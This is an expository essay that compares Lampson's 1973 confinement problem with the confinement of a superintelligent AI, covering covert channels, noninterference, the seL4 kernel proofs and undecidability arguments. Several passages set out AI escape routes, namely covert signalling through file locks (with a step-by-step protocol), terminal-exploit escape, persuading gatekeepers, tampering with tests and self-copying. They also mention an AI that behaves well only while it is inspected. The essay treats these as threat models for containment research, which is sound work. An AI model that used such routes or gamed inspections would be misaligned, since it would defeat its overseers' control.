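# Lampson's confinement problem and the confinement of a superintelligent agent: which assumptions and results carry over

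## Lampson's 1973 problem and its use by writers on AI

In computer security, the confinement problem is how to run an untrusted program on private data without letting the program pass the data on. Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, posed it in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He wanted to prevent a running program from transmitting information to any program except its caller, the program that started it and gets its results.

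Around 2010, writers on artificial intelligence took up the problem to ask whether people could keep a superintelligent system, one that far outperforms humans at almost all intellectual work, inside a sealed computer while they studied or questioned it. They adopted Lampson's name for the problem, his vocabulary of channels and some of his remedies. It is less clear how much of this applies to AI. Lampson was concerned with hired software from a dishonest supplier, whereas a superintelligent system may have no supplier outside the computer, and the people holding it worry about what the system itself might do.

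### Customer, service, owner, supervisor

Lampson's problem has four parties. The *customer* wants some work done on its data. The *service* is the program that does the work. The *owner* supplied the service and may want the customer's data. The *supervisor*, the core of the operating system, runs all the programs on the machine and allocates files, memory and processor time.

Suppose a company runs its payroll through a tax program from an outside firm. The company is the customer (strictly, the customer is the company's program that calls the tax program), the tax program is the service, and the outside firm is the owner. The company wants correct tax figures and private salary data. The firm wants payment and may also want the salary data. The supervisor is neutral, but every file and message passes through it.

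The same roles have other names in the AI setting, so this report uses one set of terms for both. The *caller* is whoever runs the program and receives its output. The *confined program* is the program under restraint, whether a tax program or an AI system. The *host* is the hardware and supervising software on which the confined program runs.

Lampson assumes that ordinary access control already works, so a customer can stop a service from reading or changing anything beyond what the customer grants it. This assumption is generous, and the comparison with AI depends on it. He also sets aside the problem of protecting the service from a customer who might want to steal its code. He studies the harm that remains possible even when access control works.

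He identified two such harms, bad work and leaked data. If the tax program produces wrong figures, the company can use them to claim its money back, but it will probably never find out if the program leaks the salaries. Lampson saw no general technical cure for bad work short of certifying the program, and he put it aside. He had some hope of preventing leaks, and he used the name "confinement problem" for leaks alone. Security researchers would call this a problem of *confidentiality*, protection against information getting out, as distinct from *integrity*, protection against unauthorised influence on data or systems.

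Lampson's requirement is strong. He wants to confine "an arbitrary program", meaning that any program, once confined, will be unable to leak information. He does not promise that the program will still be useful, and he accepts that a program that misbehaves may get stuck when it tries to escape.

### Seven leaks and three kinds of channel

Lampson builds up the problem from examples, which he numbers from 0 to 6:

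0. The service remembers the data and hands it over the next time its owner calls it.
1. It writes the data into a permanent file in the owner's directory.
2. It creates a temporary file, as any program may, and lets the owner read the file before it disappears.
3. It sends a message to a process that the owner controls, through the system's own message facility.
4. It encodes the data in the bill, which the owner has to see.
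5. It opens and closes files that the owner's program also tries to open, so that the system's file locks carry a signal from one program to the other.
6. It varies how heavily it uses the processor and the disk, and a program running alongside picks up the signal from the speed of the machine.

Any competent administrator would think of blocking the permanent file. The last two leaks, which Lampson credits to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, are much harder to anticipate, because nobody built file locks or system load to carry messages. Reducing leak 6's effect on the machine also slows the leak without ending it. The signal is noisy, but information theory supplies codes that get a message through noise, and Lampson points out that they work however small the effect is, provided it is not zero.

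Lampson sorts the paths into three kinds of channel. A *storage channel* is anything the host stores that the confined program can write and an outsider can read, at once or later. A *legitimate channel* is an output the program is meant to have, such as the bill, with extra information encoded in it. A *covert channel* is an effect never meant to carry information, such as the load on the system. All the other examples are storage channels. Later writers on security use "covert channel" more loosely to include storage channels, which can confuse anyone comparing a modern paper with the 1973 note.

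Even a small leak through the bill can be hard to remove. Lampson estimates that allowing only a few forms of bill reduces the hidden message to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it requires a different kind of measure. If the owner pays for the computing time, the amount of time used becomes a second message to the owner. Having the customer pay instead removes this message.

### The rules

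Lampson first requires a confined program to be *memoryless*: it must carry nothing over from one call to the next. When the outside firm calls its tax program on Tuesday, the program must hold no trace of the payroll it processed on Monday. Lampson thought this easy to arrange. In ALGOL, a programming language of the period, a procedure is memoryless if it has no persistent variables of its own and refers to no global ones. (An AI system that goes on learning from one session to the next breaks this rule by design.)

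A memoryless program is confined if it also obeys one rule, *total isolation*, which forbids it to call any other program. The tax program could not even have the supervisor open a file of tax tables. Lampson calls the rule "quite impractical". Another problem is that a running program makes involuntary calls on the supervisor, as when the host moves part of the program's memory out to disk or gives another program a turn on the processor. Leak 6 uses these calls.

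So Lampson relaxes the rule with *transitivity*, which lets a confined program call other programs if each of them is either trusted or confined as well. If the tax program uses an untrusted sorting routine from a third company, that routine must be confined too. The chain of calls ends at the supervisor, which nobody can confine, so the customer has to trust it. For Lampson, this means believing that the supervisor will neither leak the data nor help a confined program leak it.

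Lampson then asks what would justify believing that a supervisor is trustworthy. Someone would have to list every channel through which the supervisor could leak and then block each one. He thought the number of channels was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", but he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify them all in a system of even moderate complexity. For what he calls a plausibility argument, he therefore treats his own examples as a complete list. (He speaks of "six examples", perhaps because the rule about memory has already dealt with number 0.) His case that confinement is possible thus rests on a list that he did not claim was exhaustive.

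Storage channels he considers fairly easy to block once someone has found them. For the legitimate and covert channels he offers *masking*: the caller decides everything that the confined program puts into them. Applied to the bill, this means that the customer writes the bill, which sounds absurd. Lampson replies that companies buy from each other in this way all the time. The tax firm publishes its prices, the company works out the charge and sends a purchase order, and the service may turn the job down. The program then has no say in the figure that reaches its owner. (It does keep the right to refuse, and a refusal that depended on the data would itself give the owner one bit. Lampson does not discuss this.)

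Masking a covert channel takes one more rule, because a caller cannot control the load on a machine just by specifying it. This rule, *enforcement*, requires the supervisor to keep the program's visible effects to the caller's specification. If the company specifies that the payroll run takes ten minutes and a thousand disk reads, the supervisor slows the program down or adds unneeded disk reads until everyone else on the machine observes those numbers. If masking and enforcement both succeed, an outside observer sees the same thing whatever the confined program does. Security researchers now call this property *noninterference*.

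This padding wastes machine time, and Lampson grants that it may waste a lot. He gives one sentence to a less wasteful alternative, in which a customer who can tolerate some leakage limits the capacity of the covert channels. *Channel capacity* is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. At a capacity of one bit a minute, the program could leak about 1,440 bits in a day. Lampson does not discuss how many bits would be too many.

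### From leaky services to sealed AI

AI writers often trace the idea of sealing up a dangerous technology and studying it from outside to Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about nanotechnology. The idea did not come from Lampson. According to the Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, Drexler's book outlined a sealed laboratory for assemblers, which are hypothetical molecular machines that build objects from individual molecules. The laboratory's wall is physical, and a centimetre of material around a device a thousandth of a millimetre across is, in proportion, like kilometres of wall around a person. Later writers also credit Drexler with suggesting that machines more intelligent than humans be confined so that people could examine and safely use their outputs. A thick wall helps much less with these machines, because their outputs have to pass through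 it.

The philosopher David Chalmers encountered this difficulty in 2010 when he imagined a "leakproof singularity", in which people would let AI systems design ever more intelligent successors inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak. He conceded that a perfectly leakproof world would be impossible or at least pointless, since anyone who observes the simulated world already receives information from it. He still thought simulated worlds were a sensible precaution for the early, weaker systems.

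Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, connected this idea to Lampson's problem. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012), he set out to formalise what Chalmers had described, starting with a definition of the "AI confinement problem". The problem is to restrict an artificially intelligent entity to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, without authorisation from whoever is in charge of the confinement. A system escapes if it gets around this restriction.

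Much of this definition comes from Lampson. It still concerns information that travels through legitimate and covert channels, and Lampson had already used the word "escape". It omits only his storage channels, which the looser modern sense of "covert" includes.

The two definitions sound so alike that the changes are easy to miss. Lampson wrote about transmitting information, whereas Yampolskiy's definition covers exchanging it and so includes what the system learns from outside. Lampson also exempts the caller completely. The tax program may tell the company anything about the company's own payroll, because the company already has the payroll. Yampolskiy's definition gives nobody a standing exemption, and even the people who run the system may receive only authorised information.

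The loss of that exemption is probably the biggest difference between the two definitions. The program's answer to its caller is the one path Lampson had no reason to guard, but for an AI it may be the most dangerous. Chalmers expected a sufficiently intelligent system to talk its keepers into releasing it, and cited informal "AI-box" experiments in which a person playing the AI tried to do so. Lampson's masking rule does not prevent this, because it puts the caller in control of the channels, and here the caller is the person the AI would try to persuade.

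The standard of success has changed too. Lampson wanted confined programs to be unable to leak and did not mind if some of them stopped working. Yampolskiy proposes a protocol for a more secure environment that "might delay" the harm while humanity continues to benefit from the superintelligence. This is a weaker guarantee, with the added requirement that the confined system stay useful.

By 2016 the problem had moved further from data leaks. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy considered how researchers could safely test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a human's. They thought some natural designs would give an AGI incentives to tamper with its test environment, copy itself onto the internet, or convince its developers and operators to do dangerous things. A container, in their sense, has to prevent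 the tampering and keep the testers' observations sound.

A system that behaves well only because it is being tested is a service that does not perform as advertised. This is mostly a problem of integrity, which Lampson had set aside. He could do so partly because bad work leaves the customer with evidence, whereas a faked test result is designed to leave none.

In their follow-up guidelines, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) discuss sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments for running untrusted code. They list AI boxing, AI containment and AI confinement as keywords, and they want protection against information leakage, social engineering and cyberattacks from within the container. Lampson's rules deal with leakage. Social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access, does not arise in his problem because nearly all the parties are programs. He excluded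 cyberattacks by assuming that access control was already solved.

In a set of slides on containment, Babcock gives examples of what that assumption leaves out. A program that never calls a networking function cannot open a network connection unless it exploits a buffer overflow (writing past the end of one area of memory into another) in itself or in a library. It might also exploit a hardware fault such as RowHammer, where rapid repeated access to one row of memory flips bits in the rows next to it. Lampson's remark about ALGOL procedures relies on the same kind of guarantee and is subject to the same exceptions.

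The burden of confinement is a concern in both settings. Babcock describes light, medium and heavy degrees of containment. Light containment suits teams that have no working AGI yet and will use the software if it doesn't interfere with their work. Heavy containment is for cases that require a provable guarantee of security.

Another possible difference is that Lampson, writing in 1973, assumed a program of limited cleverness, so that his rules would stop applying once the program is smarter than the people who built the host. The table lists this difference as unsettled. Lampson's phrase "an arbitrary program" counts against it, and so do his rules, which restrict what the host lets a program do and do not mention how well the program plans. But people can block a channel only after someone has thought of it, and a cleverer program might find one that is missing from the list.

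| | Lampson's setting | The AI setting |
|---|---|---|
| Who is confined | A service that an outside owner supplied | An AI system, eventually a superintelligent one, often in the hands of the people who built it |
| Who is protected | The caller, whose private data the program handles | The caller and everyone else |
| Who is outside | The owner, perhaps with a program already listening for the signal | The rest of the world, with no accomplice necessarily waiting |
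| What the caller may receive | Anything | Only what someone has authorised |
| What counts as failure | Information reaches any program other than the caller | For Yampolskiy, any unauthorised exchange of information; for Babcock and colleagues, also tampering with the test, self-copying and manipulation of the operators |
| What the program is assumed able to do | Whatever "an arbitrary program" can do while access control holds. *To be tested:* that this tacitly means a program of limited cleverness | Find flaws in the host and persuade people, possibly better than any human could |

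## Whether confinement assumes a program of limited cleverness

Lampson's phrase "an arbitrary program" answers much of the question, because it includes the cleverest program the machine can run. A host that confined every program except the very ingenious ones would not meet his definition.

Lampson also treated confinement as a constraint imposed on a program while it runs, rather than a trait of the program. Whoever builds the host therefore doesn't need to know what the program is for or how well it plans, and applies the same constraint to a tax program and a superintelligent AI.

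This definition is demanding, but computer scientists have stated the property mathematically and proved that one small operating system kernel has it. In 1973, Lampson had neither a mathematical statement of the property nor a system shown to have it.

### A definition with no term for intelligence

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives the standard definition of noninterference and lists confinement among the policies that noninterference can express. The definition covers the users of a machine, and a "user" can be a running program.

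Goguen and Meseguer model the computer as a state machine whose state includes everything it stores. When a user issues a command, the machine moves to a new state, which depends only on the old state, the user and the command. What each user sees depends only on the current state.

Let P be the confined program and O an observer, such as a program that the outside tax firm runs on the same machine in the hope of picking up salaries. P does not interfere with O if, for every *w*,

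$$\mathrm{out}(\mathrm{run}(w),\, O) = \mathrm{out}(\mathrm{run}(\mathrm{purge}(w)),\, O)$$

The names *run* and *purge* follow Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, whose notation is easier to read than the original. The symbols mean the following:

- *w* is a finite sequence of actions, each consisting of a user and a command, such as "P opens a file, O opens a file, P closes its file".
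- run(*w*) is the state the machine reaches if it starts from its fixed initial state and carries out *w*.
- out(*s*, O) is everything O sees when the machine is in state *s*.
- purge(*w*) is *w* with all of P's actions deleted and all the other actions left in order.

The left side is what O sees after the real history. The right side is what O would have seen if P had done nothing. If the two are always equal, O cannot tell whether P did anything, let alone what. (The definition works for groups too. To protect the payroll, one would delete the actions of the company's own program along with the tax program's, because the salaries enter the machine through the company's program.)

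The formula has no term for P's intelligence. A clever program differs from a stupid one in which commands it issues and when. It may study the machine, form theories about it and change its plan after every response, but the result is still a list of commands mixed in with other users' commands. That list is one of the values of *w*, and the equation has to hold for every value. Intelligence doesn't help O either, because the two outputs it would compare are identical.

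The formula mentions the program's actions but not the program itself. McLean argued in *Security Models and Information Flow* that models of this kind need to treat programs as explicit input to the system. That would add a variable to the formula but not a measure of ability, because the property would then have to hold for every program as well as every sequence of actions.

Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference* list three assumptions behind the definition: the initial state holds nothing sensitive, information enters the machine only through commands, and users learn things only through their outputs. Goguen and Meseguer openly qualified the last assumption, supposing that users could also get information through means outside the system, which they did not try to describe.

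### The same machine with and without a file lock

A very small machine shows how the property can hold and how it can fail. It has two users, P and O. Each has one memory cell, which contains 0 or 1 and starts at 0. The command *set* writes 1 to the user's own cell, and *clear* writes 0. Each user sees only its own cell.

Suppose P sets, O sets, P clears, O clears, and P sets again. O's cell now contains 0, so O sees 0. If we delete P's three actions, O sets, then clears, and still sees 0. The property holds for this history, but there are infinitely many others, so we can't check them all one by one.

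Rushby presents a version of Goguen and Meseguer's *unwinding theorem*, which replaces the infinite task with three checks on single steps. Say that two states "look alike to O" if O's cell has the same value in both. The checks are then:

- States that look alike to O give O the same output. They do, because O's output is just its cell.
- No command from P changes how the state looks to O. This is true because P can alter only P's cell.
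- If two states look alike to O, they still look alike after the same command is carried out in both. They do, because a command from O puts the same value in O's cell either way, and a command from P leaves O's cell alone.

Any history and its purged version start in the same state. An action that the purge deletes doesn't change O's view, and if the two states look the same to O before an action that the purge keeps, they still look the same after it. By induction, O sees the same thing at the end of both, however long the history is, so no program in P's place, however intelligent, can send O a single bit on this machine.

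The system now also has one shared file, with the lock from Lampson's example 5, and two new commands, *open* and *close*. *Open* succeeds if nobody has the file open and fails with the answer "busy" if the other user has it open. O sees its own cell, as before, and the answer to its latest attempt to open the file.

P can now send a bit. To send 1, it opens the file and keeps it open. To send 0, it does nothing. O then tries to open the file and reads "busy" as 1 and success as 0.

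The formula fails for a history of two actions. Let *w* be "P opens, O opens". After *w*, O sees "busy". After the purged history, "O opens", O sees that it has opened the file. The two outputs differ, which violates the property because it must hold for every history.

No redefinition of "look alike" would help, because one of the step-by-step checks would still fail. If the state in which the file is free and the state in which P has it open look alike to O, O's next attempt to open the file makes them look different, so the third check fails. If the two states do not look alike, P's command has changed O's view, so the second check fails.

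A real leak also needs timing, because the receiver has to know when a new bit is ready and the sender has to know when the receiver has read it. Lampson's protocol uses three files, which he calls *data*, *sendclock* and *receiveclock*. An open file stands for "true" and a closed one for "false". Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, a set of lecture slides, restates the protocol with slightly different file names. To send one bit:

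1. The sender opens *data* if the bit is 1 and leaves it closed if the bit is 0.
2. The sender opens *sendclock* to signal that the bit is ready.
3. The receiver, which has been trying *sendclock* over and over, finds it busy. It then tries *data* and records 1 if that file is busy and 0 if it is free.
4. The receiver opens *receiveclock* to signal that it has the bit.
5. The sender finds *receiveclock* busy and closes *sendclock*.
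6. The receiver finds *sendclock* free and closes *receiveclock*.
7. The sender finds *receiveclock* free and can start on the next bit.

Testing a file means opening it for a moment, so each side may briefly block the other. Lampson's procedure for opening a file therefore retries until it succeeds. The sender never writes to the files. It needs only permission to read files that the owner can write, which an ordinary access-control system might well grant.

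The whole routine takes a few lines of code and needs no intelligence to run. Whether a program can signal to O depends entirely on whether the host has the lock, so a short script could do it on the machine with the lock, and even a superintelligence could not on the machine without it.

Lampson's remedy also changes the host. If someone tries to write to a file that a confined program is reading, the supervisor makes a copy for the confined program to keep reading, and the writer goes ahead without learning that anyone was reading the file. On the small machine, O's attempt to open the file now always succeeds, so the history that broke the formula no longer does. But copies take up disk space, so if O can see how much space is left, P can signal by causing copies to be made, and the formula fails on a different history.

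### What the seL4 proof establishes

Noninterference is easy to prove for a machine with two memory cells, but many people long thought it infeasible to prove for the code of a working operating system. In 2013 Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, published what they believed was the first complete, machine-checked proof of noninterference for a general-purpose *microkernel*. A microkernel is an operating system core reduced to the few functions that need full control of the hardware. File systems, network software and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. The seL4 microkernel had 8,830 lines of C code at the time, whereas mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines, according to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*.

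The kernel divides the machine into partitions, each with its own memory and programs. A policy states which partitions may send information to which others. The theorem concerns any two states, *s* and *t*, that the system can reach. Suppose that *s* and *t* agree on the scheduler's private data and on the contents of partition *p* and every other partition that the policy allows to influence *p* over the next *n* steps. Then *p* has the same contents after *n* steps from either state, even if the other partitions differed at the start.

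This property is called *nonleakage*, a variant of noninterference that does not delete actions as the 1982 definition does. seL4 runs partitions on a fixed schedule, so every partition may know how many turns the others have had. Deleting those turns would make no sense, so the theorem guarantees only that a partition's contents stay hidden, not the fact that it ran.

The theorem has four conditions. The kernel's internal data must be in order at the start, the distribution of access rights must match the policy, all interrupts except the timer's must be off, and the system must hold a spare copy of any access right that crosses between partitions. None of these conditions limits what the programs inside the partitions compute.

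Murray and colleagues assume in their threat model that all the software outside the kernel is malicious and works together to break the policy once the system has started. As in Lampson's problem, the attacker is an arbitrary program, and it may run any instructions and attempt any kernel call. It also knows the configuration and all the code, including the kernel's, and lacks only the private contents of other partitions.

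The theorem covers storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels. The 2013 version also assumed that the compiler, hardware, start-up code and 450 lines of assembly code were correct.

Murray and colleagues proved nonleakage for the kernel's abstract specification, which runs to 4,970 lines, rather than directly for its C code. An earlier project had already proved that the code does only what this specification allows, and they chose a form of nonleakage that carries over from a specification to any correct implementation of it. This required a specification that left the kernel no free choice whose result a program might see, because an implementation could base such a choice on a secret and so leak it.

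Work on the information-flow proof took 21 months and about 51 person-months, 23 of them spent removing free choices from the specification. The proof has 27,756 lines, a little over three for each line of C. The earlier proof of correctness took much more effort. Murray and colleagues put it at about 25 person-years, while Heiser gives 11, excluding the investment in reusable tools.

Later proofs have extended the result. One, described by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, shows that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C code, so the compiler need not be trusted. In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains seL4 proofs, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors. According to a talk at the seL4 Summit (2026), the Arm proofs had to cover virtual processors, which the earlier security proofs did not include. As of March 2026, Heiser wrote, the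 verification applied only to a single processor core.

The attempt to prove the theorem also revealed leaks that nobody had been looking for. seL4 deletes an object when the last access right to it disappears, so a program that gives up its own right might be able to tell whether another partition still holds one, much as a program learns something from a file lock. Murray and colleagues report that some of the channels they found surprised even people who had worked on the kernel for years. They closed the deletion channel by requiring the spare copies, which no program can reach, so that a right shared across partitions is never the last.

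This partly answers Lampson's doubt that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel. Analysts can find every channel that the mathematical model can represent by trying to prove that none exist and seeing where the proof fails, so they don't have to think of the leak beforehand.

### Where cleverness comes back in

Most computer systems have no such proof. People trust them for other reasons, some of which are much weaker when the program is clever.

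Lampson's argument relies on a list of leaks, and it covers only those "which I have been able to think of". The security of a host that depends on such a list is therefore a matter of how inventive the program is compared with the list's author. The list may also have to be long. Shmatikov's slides summarise an analysis of Secure Xenix, a hardened Unix operating system, which found 140 variables that programs could both see and alter, 25 of which could serve as covert channels.

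Testing has a similar weakness, because testers try only some of the possible sequences of actions, while noninterference is a claim about all of them. A stupid program is unlikely to hit on a bad sequence that thousands of hours of testing missed, but a clever one can search for it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* described an unreleased AI model that had found critical flaws in some of the most widely used browsers and operating systems. The model also built five multi-step attacks that needed little or no action by the victim.

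seL4 itself has passed a well-known test. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA invited people to break into a drone that ran on seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded. This is decent evidence about the people who tried. It says very little about a superintelligence, and if the theorem were the only evidence, the case for the kernel would be nearly as strong.

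A third approach is to certify the program instead of the host. The program's sophistication matters directly here, because somebody has to understand the program well enough to show that it will behave. There are also mathematical limits on what anyone can prove about programs in general. Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Verifying a kernel of 10,000 lines is feasible, but a superintelligent AI would be far larger, and nobody knows how to write a full specification of what it should do. The AI might also behave well during an inspection because it recognised that it was being inspected. Confining the program avoids these problems, which is a good reason to prefer Lampson's approach when the program is hard to understand.

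A clever program may still find a leak in a proved host wherever the real machine differs from the model. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* says that the hardware model does not capture every channel and that information-flow proofs "can never be absolute". Murray and colleagues give the example of engineers who move the kernel to a processor with extra registers and forget to clear them when one partition's turn ends and another's begins. The next program can then read what the last one left there. The proof might still succeed, because the kernel never reads those registers and the model does not include them.

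The proofs also don't cover some of the kernel's own code. At one point in 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* listed start-up, debugging interfaces and address translation for devices as unverified. The July release fixed a potential kernel crash on older Arm processors, among other problems (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release*, 2026). For the next release, the developers audited unverified code. In *seL4 News*, the Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues and describes the result as stronger security in the parts of the kernel that the proofs don't cover.

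### Whether the smarter adversary wins

Writers on AI containment expect a superintelligent system to look for these gaps. Babcock's slides on *The AGI Containment Problem* start from the possibility that future AIs will be smart enough to discover new kinds of vulnerability. An AI with almost any goal might have a reason to look for one, since exploiting it can give the AI outside resources or control of the machine.

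Some of Babcock's examples involve parts of the system that few people would think to guard. Engineers often read a program's output in a terminal window, which treats certain sequences of characters as instructions. A flaw documented in 2008 in xterm, a common terminal program, let text on the screen run commands on the reader's computer. An AI that could only print text might have escaped through it. An image file can also run commands if the software that displays it has a suitable bug. Babcock also imagines one part of an AI attacking another "by thinking a malformed thought".

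The reply is that a sound proof does not get weaker as the adversary gets smarter. No chess player, however skilled, can checkmate a lone king with only a king and a knight, because no such checkmate position exists. Likewise, if no sequence of actions carries information from P to O, a superintelligence cannot find one. It can only look for something the proof left out. Babcock partly agrees, insisting in the slides that vulnerabilities "aren't magic" and recommending architectural repairs in the long run.

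The reply seems right that Lampson's problem does not assume a program of limited cleverness, but much of the evidence that a particular host solves the problem does. The practical dispute is therefore about how much of the host is covered by a proof, and the AI writers have the stronger case for the machines that run large AI systems. These systems run mainly on graphics processors. Babcock quotes a former developer at Nvidia, the chip maker, who in 2015 put the size of a graphics driver at one to two million lines, plus about another million for each programming interface it supports. Even one million lines is more than a hundred times the size of seL4. If the driver's specification were larger in the same proportion, verifying it would take more than ten thousand times as much effort under Heiser's rule. Splitting the driver into separate modules would reduce that, though Heiser warns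 that the theoretical savings are optimistic.

AI may also reduce the labour that verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. These proofs don't show that a whole host is free of leaks, but they suggest that the decades of expert labour behind seL4 are a poor guide to how much work such a proof will take from now on.

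Letting a clever AI write the proof that is supposed to confine it is less risky than it sounds, at least as far as the proof itself is concerned. In Isabelle, the software the seL4 team uses, a small checking program has to accept every step, regardless of who wrote it, and other people can write independent checkers to confirm the result. People still have to decide whether the theorem is the one they need and whether its assumptions fit the machine. The seL4 Foundation warns that proofs establish what their authors have stated, "not necessarily what you mean". An AI that wrote the statement as well as the proof could leave a channel out of the model, and every checker would still accept the result.

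## What undecidability proofs say about confining a superintelligence

A proof about the host can cover every program, however clever, but another proof seems to conflict with this. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues from computability theory, the study of which questions an algorithm can answer, that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. The 2021 journal version got a lot of press coverage.

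The central theorem is correct, but it concerns a different task from Lampson's.

### The program HaltHarm

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. They call the machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict that running R on D will harm humans, and otherwise lets it act. This gives them two problems:

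- The *harming problem* is to compute Harm(R, D), which is true if running R on D will harm humans and false if it won't.
- The *control problem* is to compute Control(R, D), which disables the run if Harm(R, D) is true and allows it if Harm(R, D) is false.

Control relies on Harm, so "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" argues that no algorithm can compute Harm. The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. If an algorithm did, someone could use it to write a program G that takes the code of any program and checks whether that program halts when given its own code. G then runs forever if the algorithm's answer is yes, and halts if the answer is no. When G is run on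 its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, so the algorithm is wrong about G.

Alfonseca and colleagues then construct a two-line program, where T is any program and I is any input to it:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    execute T(I)
    execute HarmHumans()
```

The first line of HaltHarm runs T on I. The second line runs only if T halts, and it calls HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and takes a finite time. T itself cannot harm anyone, because Alfonseca and colleagues take it to be a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer with no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if and only if T halts on I. If an algorithm for Harm existed, we could apply it to HaltHarm to determine whether T halts on I, for every T and I. Turing showed that this is impossible, so no algorithm computes Harm.

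So far the theorem is about programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine must be able to simulate any Turing machine and that its language includes at least one harmful operation. They conclude that no algorithm solves the containment problem.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, objects to this step and points out that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. People can carry out any program with pencil and paper, but they have reasons for choosing which ones to carry out. The ability to simulate any Turing machine also isn't a sign of superintelligence, since an ordinary laptop can do this within the limits of its memory.

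### Whether leakage is undecidable too

Lampson was worried about leaks rather than harm in general. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is a natural way to extend the result to leaks. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. It does not cover properties that depend on how a program computes its outputs, such as running time or memory use.

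Rice's theorem covers only properties of a program's input-output behaviour. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that this restriction matters for confinement. Fox takes the idea of a "contained machine" from Lampson and Yampolskiy and requires that neither the machine's output nor its way of computing that output leak classified information. If a harmless program is changed so that it starts by writing a secret into an empty part of memory and then erasing it, its outputs stay the same, but anyone watching the memory can read the secret. Containment in this sense is not a property of input-output behaviour, so Rice's theorem does not apply. Fox concludes, against Alfonseca and colleagues, that the decidability of containment remains open.

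Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but a direct proof in the style of HaltHarm may well show that containment is undecidable. If a machine can run a program T without leaking anything and then print a secret, it is contained exactly when T never halts. Fox also expects containment to be undecidable, partly because people playing an AI have persuaded human gatekeepers to release them. That seems to be the wrong kind of evidence, since whether a gatekeeper can be persuaded has no bearing on whether an algorithm can decide containment.

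Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a direct proof for a simpler definition of leakage. A program receives one secret bit and publishes a sequence of values. It keeps the secret if the published sequence is the same for both values of the bit, ignoring timing. Pérez-Acle proves that no procedure can confirm every program that keeps the secret without also confirming some that leak, and that no procedure can do the reverse for leaks. Two short programs illustrate why:

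- The first runs T on I and then publishes the secret bit. It keeps the secret exactly when T never halts.
- The second publishes "1" at once if the secret is 1. If the secret is 0, it runs T on I first and then publishes "1". It leaks exactly when T never halts, because then one version of the report contains a "1" and the other stays empty forever.

A procedure that could confirm either kind of program in every case could also confirm, for every T that runs forever, that T never stops. No procedure can do that, because however long we wait, T might stop at the next step. Forbidden actions are easier to detect, because anyone watching the program will eventually see one if it happens.

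### Deciding in advance and constraining a run

Everything so far concerns an inspector who has to predict what a program will do by reading it. Lampson's host doesn't have to predict anything under total isolation, because it refuses every call to another program, whatever the confined program is trying to do.

One of Pérez-Acle's examples illustrates the difference. A program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and Pérez-Acle describes the conjecture as still open in November 2026. An inspector would therefore have to prove the conjecture to certify the program as harmless. A host can run the program without such a proof, provided it gives the program no means of opening the safe.

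Alfonseca and colleagues also rely on isolation. Their proof needs T to be harmless however long it runs, which they justify by saying that T is isolated. They also say that anyone computing Harm would have to simulate R without affecting the outside world. If isolation didn't work, the reduction would fail, because T might do harm before it halted. They don't deny that people could put an AI in a sealed metal cage, but they object that doing so would forgo its benefits.

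The proofs also apply as much to a tax program as to a superintelligence. The Goldbach program, for example, is a few lines long and has no intelligence. The same mathematics, already known in 1973, implies that no algorithm can sort all tax programs into leaky and safe ones.

Intelligence could still affect how often the hard cases come up. Pérez-Acle ran 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstruction came from programs designed to cause it, not from typical ones. Alfonseca and colleagues note that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a nuclear war, yet people open apps every day without worrying. They doubt that this practical confidence extends to a superintelligence. Their doubt seems reasonable, since a system trying to get past an inspector might write the kind of program that the inspector can't judge. But this argument depends on the system's incentives,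 which the theorem doesn't address.

An inspector can also ask for programs built to be easy to check, which the theorem doesn't rule out. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no algorithm can prove or refute every statement, but we still have a proof of Pythagoras' theorem. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people can't fully control advanced AI, yet accepts that they can verify a simple tic-tac-toe program from its source code. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose building larger systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. With *proof-carrying code*, which *Provably safe systems* (2023) recommends for AI, whoever supplies a program must also supply a proof that it is safe. The host only checks the proof, which takes finite time, and rejects the program if the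 check fails.

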